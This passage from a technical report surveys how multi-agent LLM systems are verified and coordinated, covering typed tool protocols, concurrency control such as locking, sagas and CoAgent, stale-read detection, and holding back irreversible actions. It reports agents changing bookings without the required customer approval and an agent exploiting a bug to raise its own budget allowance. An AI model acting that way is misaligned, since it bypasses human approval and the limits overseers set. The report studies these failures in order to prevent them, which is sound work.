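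In simple cases, a scaffold can make the assumption true by setting a time limit and recording "no verdict" when it expires, as described earlier. The chart can then treat "no verdict" as a refusal.

A bigger omission is that the chart language has messages but no locks. Two actions that take the repository lock and the test server in opposite orders can deadlock even though the theorem holds. *TraceFix* includes locks in its model, so TLC would find this deadlock. With ZipperGen, the scaffold would have to prevent it separately, for example by making all actions acquire shared resources in the same order.

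### Typed sessions for a single agent

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) uses ideas from session types to enforce the order of one agent's actions, which the gate in *TraceFix* does not do. For each tool, the developer states when the agent may use it and what state the agent is in afterwards. A deploying agent might move from "waiting" to "approved" to "deployed", with the deployment tool available only in the "approved" state. On every turn, the scaffold offers the model only the tools allowed in the current state and rejects any other call before it can have an effect.

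The Concordat library runs some checks when the developer defines the agent. It confirms that the agent can reach every state and that every state leads to a permitted ending. It also rejects a specialised version of an agent if that version takes a shortcut, such as a refund agent with an extra tool that skips human approval.

Sikaroudi tested the library on 50 airline customer-service tasks in which the agent must get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. Simulated customers at first refused to say it and told the agent to "just do it and stop asking". An agent with the rule only in its prompt changed bookings without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1. The Concordat agent never changed a booking without a "yes", and its success rate did not differ significantly from that of the other agent.

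The zero was guaranteed, because the gate and the measurement both searched the customer's last message for "yes" or a close variant. As Sikaroudi notes, this test would accept "yes, but not that one". The ordinary agent's failures are more informative. In the first set of runs with Claude, it broke the rule in 13 tasks, and the benchmark still gave full marks in eight of them because the booking ended up as expected. Someone who looks only at outcomes can easily miss that an agent has skipped a check.

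A Concordat protocol covers one agent, and the library does not derive it from a plan for the whole system, so two agents could each follow their own protocol and wait for each other forever. An approval can also go stale. If the coding subagent saves version 8 while the deploying agent is in the "approved" state, the deployment tool stays available unless the developer has connected the two events.

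### From the verified model to the running system

All of these tools verify a description of the system, and the system may behave differently. With TraceFix, this is mainly because a language model has to follow the verified program from its prompt. ZipperGen avoids this by running the projected programs itself and calling models only inside individual actions, so a model cannot skip a "receive". But Lean checked the mathematical definitions and proofs, while developers use a separate Python program, which could contain ordinary bugs. An early version of Concordat had such a bug, which let an agent increase its own allowance by handing another agent a negative budget.

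Static analysers have to recover the workflow from code, and any mistake in doing so affects the rest of the analysis. *Agentproof* recognises a human approval step in LangGraph by looking for "human" in its name, so it would overlook a step called "sign_off" and could wrongly report that approval is missing. *Agentproof* reports no errors in the nodes and arrows recovered from 27 test cases, but those used simplified stand-ins for the frameworks. Some frameworks also let a workflow change while it runs, after which the analysis no longer applies.

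*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) relies on a person to map events in the agent's log to states in the formal model. The framework allows the language model to make any choice and offers 23 rule templates, including one that requires approval immediately before a high-risk tool call. Although the paper emphasizes model checking, its main result comes from analyzing the logs of finished runs, with 86.67% accuracy on 15 synthetic scenarios. Because the runs are already finished, this analysis can detect an email sent without approval but can't prevent it. The part that checks the agent during a run scored only 6.67%, because many violations extended over more steps than it could track. A simpler method that checked conditions before and after each action scored 80%, which was not significantly worse than the log analysis. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias.

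Rechecking after every change helps keep the description matched to the system. APSIS takes a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow, so a team could run it each time someone edits the code. Xavier and colleagues recommend making such a check a mandatory step before deployment, in a build system that the workflow's developers can't modify. Even then, the analysis covers only what developers know in advance. A coding agent chooses which files to read and change as it works, so the scaffold can detect some conflicts only while the agents are running.

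## Concurrency control while agents run

Databases have a similar problem, because many programs use the same data at once and nobody can tell in advance which records each will read or write. A database lets the programs run and intervenes when their reads and writes conflict, which is called concurrency control. The usual standard of correctness is serializability, which requires a concurrent run to have the same result as running the programs one after another in some order.

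Lyu and colleagues apply this standard to agents through two requirements. Every read must return what the agent would have seen in that order, and every shared item must end up with the value that order would have produced. Any order is acceptable, so if the planner and the coding subagent both update the release notes, either can go first as long as both changes survive.

If each agent would do its task correctly when running alone, a serializable run is also correct. But serializability doesn't help with goal conflicts. If three agents each port the same program to a different language, they could run one after another, and only the last agent's user would get the language they asked for.

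There is a simple test for serializability. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if both used the same item, at least one of them changed it, and the first agent got there first. If the arrows form no cycle, the run is serializable. (The test is slightly too strict, because some runs with a cycle also end correctly.)

### The canary case

Lyu and colleagues recorded a run that fails this test. Two agents were working on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs an application as many small services. Each service starts from an image, a packaged copy of its software. A faulty update had put three services, including one called geo, on the wrong image. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of geo that would later receive a small share of the live traffic.

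1. A lists the services and finds three with the bad image.
2. B reads geo's image, which is still the bad one.
3. B creates the canary with the same image.
4. A repairs the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. This could not have happened if they had run one after the other. If A had run first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had run first, A would have found the canary as a fourth faulty service. Instead, B read geo's image before A changed it, and A listed the services before B added the canary, so the arrows form a cycle.

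The fault stays hidden until the canary gets traffic at the next release. Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have done the same. This may go too far, since A's final check listed the canary and A dismissed it as outside the incident, though A had no particular reason to suspect it.

The problem came from what the agents read, so giving each one its own area to write in, a common precaution, would not have helped. Their writes never overlapped, because A changed only existing services and B only created a new one.

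### Locking and retrying

In two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it changes. Several agents can hold a shared lock on the same item, but while one agent holds an exclusive lock, no other agent can lock that item. Once an agent releases a lock, it cannot take another. In the usual version, it keeps all its locks until it finishes.

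Lyu and colleagues replayed the canary case with locks. Agents A and B both began by reading widely, so each held shared locks on much of the cluster. A then needed an exclusive lock on geo, which B had read, and B needed one for the new canary, which fell within the list A had read, so they deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The system restarted B, which had to wait again until A finished. The run took 53.1 seconds, longer than the 50.2 seconds it took to run the agents one after the other. Taking locks in a fixed order would prevent such deadlocks, but agents seldom know at the start what they will need to change.

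Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without locks, then checks when an agent finishes whether anything the agent read has since changed. If so, the system discards the agent's work and the agent starts again. In the canary case, B had read the whole cluster, so all three of A's repairs counted as conflicts, although only the one to geo mattered. B lost about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

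Both methods work well in databases, where a transaction typically takes milliseconds and a retry takes little work. They also rely on the database's ability to keep unfinished changes in a private buffer or roll them back. A live cluster can't do either by itself. An agent that changes a service usually has to see the effect before it can decide what to do next, and by then other agents can see it too.

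### Separate copies, merged later

Each agent can instead work on its own copy and merge the result at the end. This suits source code, and the CAID figures that Yang and colleagues cite suggest it helps. But an ordinary merge tool compares lines of text, so it detects when two agents have edited the same line but not when one has renamed a function that another calls from a different file.

A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, is a data structure that merges simultaneous edits automatically and gives every copy the same result, whatever order the edits arrive in. *CodeCRDT* (2025) uses one for agents that write code together. In 600 trials, the agents' copies of the text always ended up identical, but the code could still contain contradictions. Working in parallel made the agents 11% to 52% faster per character on five of six tasks. Speed per character overstates the benefit,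 because the parallel agents also tended to write more code than the task needed.

Some changes can't be sensibly merged. If one agent writes that a project's database is PostgreSQL and another writes that it is DynamoDB, keeping both statements is worse than keeping only one. An agent also can't make a private copy of a production cluster and merge it back later.

### Compensation

With compensation, a change takes effect immediately, but the system prepares an action that can undo it. Database researchers call a series of such steps a saga, and *SagaLLM* (2025) applies the idea to agents by pairing each operation with a compensating one. If an agent books a hotel and then can't find a flight, the compensating operation cancels the hotel booking.

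A system must prepare to undo a change before making it, because the change may destroy the information needed to reverse it. For example, a deleted database cannot be restored without a copy. In the system that Lyu and colleagues built, each tool therefore has three parts: one saves whatever an undo would require, one makes the change, and one reverses it. For a database deletion, the first part makes the copy.

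When the system undoes a change, it also has to undo whatever depended on that change to avoid a causal cascade. Undoing an action may have a cost, such as a cancellation fee.

### How CoAgent works

*CoAgent*, the system from Lyu and colleagues, combines compensation with the model's own judgement. It ranks the agents before they start, and the run must end as if they had worked in that order. Four rules achieve this:

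- An agent sees the changes of agents ranked before it, but not of those ranked after it. The system serves older values from saved copies or recorded results, or by temporarily undoing later changes.
- Changes take effect immediately.
- If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the later one gets a notice with the new value. Its model decides whether the change matters and redoes only the actions that depended on the old value.
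- If two agents change the same item in the wrong order, the system undoes the later-ranked agent's change with its registered inverse and puts the changes in the right order, without asking either model.

In the canary case, A ranked first. When A repaired geo, B got a notice, read geo's image again and corrected the canary with a single command. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's change, and the whole run took 32.8 seconds. A needed no notice about the canary, because in the chosen order the canary doesn't exist yet when A lists the services.

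Notices of changes go only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones. Suppose x and y are both 8. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. Both read 8 and write 4. If each then gets a notice of the other's change, they both write 2, then 1, and so on forever, which is a livelock. With a fixed ranking, the first agent sets x to 4 and is finished. The second gets a notice and changes y from 4 to 2, which gives the same result as running the two agents in sequence.

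Lyu and colleagues prove that the run is serializable under three assumptions. Each agent must be able to do its task when running alone. Every action must go through a registered tool that correctly declares what it reads and changes. An agent that gets a notice must judge correctly what the notice affects.

The second assumption rules out free use of the shell, where a command can change almost anything. *CoAgent* instead has a separate agent that can read the system but not change it, and builds new tools on request. Over 71 cluster-repair tasks, this agent built 25 tools. Twelve of them made changes, and all twelve had a working inverse. Agents with these tools completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents with a shell. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to the tool list, which served as a checklist of likely faults, so the result is only weak evidence about concurrency.

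### Ten workloads with built-in conflicts

To compare the methods, Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks and five cluster-repair tasks from existing benchmarks. For each, they designed a conflicting task for a second agent. They ran every pair ten times under each method, using DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model.

| Method | Speed relative to one agent after the other | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
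| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | An agent misjudged a notice in 5% of trials |

Optimistic control used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents in sequence, and *CoAgent* used 1.15 times as many. With two agents, perfect coordination could at most double the speed, and in practice the slower task limits the speedup. *CoAgent* therefore achieved most of the possible speedup.

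The most important figure for safety is the 5%. In five of 100 trials, the agent received the notice but wrongly concluded that it didn't matter, and the run ended incorrectly. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, which seems likely, but they did not test any on these workloads. Longer tasks would bring more notices, and if each carried an independent 5% risk, a task with 20 notices would go wrong 64% of the time.

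*CoAgent*'s guarantee is therefore weaker than that of the release rule, whose proof holds for any model output. Suppose the reviewing subagent has read version 7 when it receives notice that version 8 has replaced it. *CoAgent* lets the model decide whether to restart the review. The deployment tool should still compare fingerprints, so that if the model decides wrongly, the tool refuses the deployment instead of releasing an unreviewed version.

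### Why Khan measured much lower costs

Khan, who defined the four anomalies described earlier, also built programs to prevent them and found that prevention could add little overhead. One program uses locks. Another uses a form of snapshot isolation, a kind of optimistic control in which an operation works from a snapshot of the shared data and the system rejects its result if the data it read has since changed.

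Snapshot isolation increased token use by about 8% on one workload, where a planner and an executor took turns. Khan could not establish any increase on the other two. Sessions with locking cost up to 1.6 times as much with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both maximums came from a workload in which a chain of three agents handled a support ticket. Locking added little to the cost of the other two workloads.

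These figures look hard to reconcile with a method that used 1.83 times the tokens in the other study. Much of the explanation is how often agents collide. Lyu and colleagues chose their pairs so that the agents would conflict, while some of Khan's agents had little opportunity to. When Khan deliberately increased the contention in a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, the extra token use followed a straight line:

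extra tokens ≈ 0.1% + 108% × share of operations rejected

If the system rejects 10% of operations, token use rises by about 11%. If it rejects 90%, token use nearly doubles, which is close to what Lyu and colleagues found.

The other difference is how much work each rejection wastes. Each of Khan's operations consists of one read, one stretch of generation and one write, so a rejection wastes about one model response. In the canary case, a restart discarded everything the agent had done. An agent that makes 30 model calls and learns of a conflict at the end must repeat all 30. Designers can reduce this waste by checking for conflicts after each step, but an agent can't simply repeat steps that have already changed the outside world.

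Khan's low figures also leave out some of the harm. In the workload with an editor and a reviewer, both methods rejected the reviewer's write in every session, so the model's finished review never took effect. The methods prevented stale reviews with almost no overhead only because they blocked every review. In the release system, the same outcome would mean that no version ever got an approval. An evaluation should therefore count the tasks that agents completed as well as the anomalies prevented.

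To reduce overhead, one version of snapshot isolation skips the check for operations that write nothing. It let stale data through in 3% of the support-ticket sessions, when an agent read an early version of the ticket and passed its conclusion to the next agent without writing anything to the shared store. Reviewers and monitors often work this way, so a scaffold should check their reads too.

### What ran and what was only verified

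Khan arranges the protections in five levels, each of which adds one to the level before.

| Level | Additional protection | How Khan tested it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Live agents |
| 1 | No stale generation | Live agents |
| 2 | No causal cascade | Replays of real model sessions |
| 3 | No tool-effect reordering | Verified code and artificial schedules |
| 4 | No phantom tool | Verified code and artificial schedules |

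For level 2, Khan ran 600 sessions in which one model wrote a plan, another carried it out and a supervisor could withdraw it. Supervisors withdrew 120 plans. Khan then replayed the sessions through two programs. The unprotected program kept the results of all 120 withdrawn plans, while the level 2 program removed them all. Khan calls this a live run, but although the models' decisions were real, the program handled them only after the sessions had ended.

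Levels 3 and 4 have not been tested with live agents. In 1,000 artificial schedules, their programs prevented the fault every time, and the unprotected versions failed every time. Those results confirm what the proofs already imply. The closest thing to a practical test of level 3 is the LangGraph tool-call experiment described earlier.

Khan checked the proofs with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The proofs assume that the ordinary locks inside the program work correctly. Unlike *CoAgent*'s proof, they hold regardless of what the model writes, because the program rejects any stale write without checking whether the change mattered. But this means it also rejects harmless stale writes, such as those of the editing agent whose decision never changed when Khan showed it the newer value.

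### Finding out what an agent read

All these checks need a record of what each agent has read, and agents don't reliably provide one. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that builds the record itself. Agents fetch shared items from the server over HTTP, and the server logs each item and its version. When an agent writes something, the server rejects the write if any other item in that agent's log has changed since the agent read it. The agent then has to read the changed item again.

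In one example, two agents read a description of a project's database and start writing code and tests for it. A third agent then switches the project to a different database. A check for outdated information rejects the first two agents' work, and they start again from the new description. Without the check, they would save work for the wrong database and no error would appear. In a test on planning data pipelines, 590 of 639 writes relied on outdated information without the check, and none of 638 did with it.

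The server can't detect everything an agent relies on, because an agent may use something it read several steps earlier that is still in its context, without making a new request. On the main workload, only 26.1% of the items agents referred to in a step matched a request in that step. Keeping the log for the whole session raised coverage to 99.8% of the items agents reported using, but agents also named many items they hadn't used. After correcting for this, Khan estimates the true coverage at less than 70%. The proofs for *S-Bus* cover only the reads that the server can detect.

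*S-Bus* is meant for agents that each write to their own item and read one another's. When several agents wrote to a single shared document, its check made the results worse. All the resulting documents contained contradictions, compared with 85.6% when later writes replaced earlier ones. This happened because the server kept every agent's contribution, including those that conflicted.

Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, suggest recording everything an agent receives through its tools and instructions. They use "footprint" to mean the full list of what a task reads and changes. To show why this record matters, they had agents remove an outdated option from Django, a widely used web framework. One agent deleted a stored field that another part of the code still read when debugging. The plan didn't mention this dependency, so nothing looked wrong until the final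 tests failed.

Running the subtasks in sequence always worked. Running them in parallel, in the order the plan required, saved about 40% of the time but produced faulty code. The researchers gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which found the missing dependencies. The corrected plan worked and was 1.23 times as fast as the sequential one. However, the experiment had only five runs per condition, and the speedup doesn't count the time spent on the failed attempt that revealed the dependencies. On an easier task with detailed instructions, agents repaired one another's mistakes even without coordination and finished up to 2.4 times as fast. Strict control is therefore not always worth the extra time.

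### What happens in large coding projects

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, gives a first-hand account of agents with equal roles that used a shared file to claim tasks. They had to lock the file before changing it. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, some tried to take a lock they already had, and some changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three.

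Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more instructions in the prompt didn't help. A scaffold that takes and releases locks for the agents would prevent most of these mistakes. It would not remove the waiting, which was a bottleneck even when the agents used the lock correctly.

Cursor then tried optimistic control, which was simpler and more robust. But the agents started to avoid difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes. Lin blames the lack of clear responsibility, though the agents may also have avoided large changes because these are more likely to clash with another agent's work. In the design that finally worked, planners divide up the project and each worker uses its own copy of the code. At its peak, the system recorded about 1,000 changes an hour.

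Cursor also removed an "integrator" agent that checked and merged all the work, because it couldn't keep up with hundreds of workers. Requiring every change to be free of errors slowed the system too, because many agents would rush to fix the same small mistake. Lin recommends accepting a low, steady rate of errors and cleaning up a snapshot before release. This is reasonable for an experimental browser that nobody outside the company was meant to use. For the release system, this approach suggests letting the coding subagents save imperfect versions and applying strict checks at deployment, where mistakes reach users.

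In an Anthropic experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours on a fantasy game. Each agent submitted its changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge code into the main version. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Newer models got most of their changes merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so by hardly working together, with the typical agent writing nearly all the code in the files it touched. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work. A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents have learned either to coordinate or to keep apart. It is also a poor measure of success, since every group's game was bad. As the canary case shows, agents that never edit the same file can still rely on outdated information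 about each other's work.

### Holding back irreversible actions

Retrying and compensation work only when the system can undo a mistake, which it can't do for emails and many payments. *CoAgent* makes such actions an exception to its rule that changes take effect immediately. Whoever registers a tool that has no inverse marks it as unrecoverable. The system then waits to run it until every agent ranked earlier has finished, so that none of them can still change anything the action depends on.

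*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) divides effects into three main kinds. Reversible effects, such as a refundable flight booking, happen immediately, and the system cancels them if the task fails. Bufferable effects, such as a change to a local file, wait in a buffer. Irreversible effects, such as an email, are held until certain conditions are met. For example, an agent that books a trip and tries to send a confirmation email is told that the email is queued, and can continue working. The email goes out only when all the other steps have succeeded and no earlier task can still change the same booking.

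In a test with 1,000 emails, *Atomix* stopped all 500 that should not have gone out and sent all 500 that should. This result follows from the design if the developer has classified the tool correctly, but a mail tool mislabeled as reversible sends the email at once. Developers also have to list the items each tool can affect. A list that is too long makes tasks wait unnecessarily (in this report's terms, it fails closed), while one that is too short can allow a conflicting change (it fails open).

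Mohammadi and colleagues gave an agent customer-service tasks in which 30% of tool calls failed. The agent completed 57% of the tasks cleanly with *Atomix* and 53% when it could return to a saved checkpoint, a difference well within chance. But undoing work by returning to a checkpoint isn't enough, because it restores only the agent's own state and can't recall an email sent since the checkpoint was saved.

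Even a gate can't ensure that two irreversible actions either both succeed or both fail. If a task ends with a payment and an email to different services, the payment may go through and the email may then fail permanently. *Atomix* reports this to the operator as a partial result. A gate also can't hold back an action when the agent needs its outcome to continue, such as asking a customer a question and waiting for the reply. Approval then has to come while other parts of the task are still unfinished.

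The gates in *CoAgent* and *Atomix* establish that an action's preconditions are settled, but not that the action is a good idea. For example, an email could go out at the right time to the wrong 10,000 people. In the release system, the mail tool should check that version 7 is live and that no rollback is in progress, and require a person to approve the exact text and recipient list.
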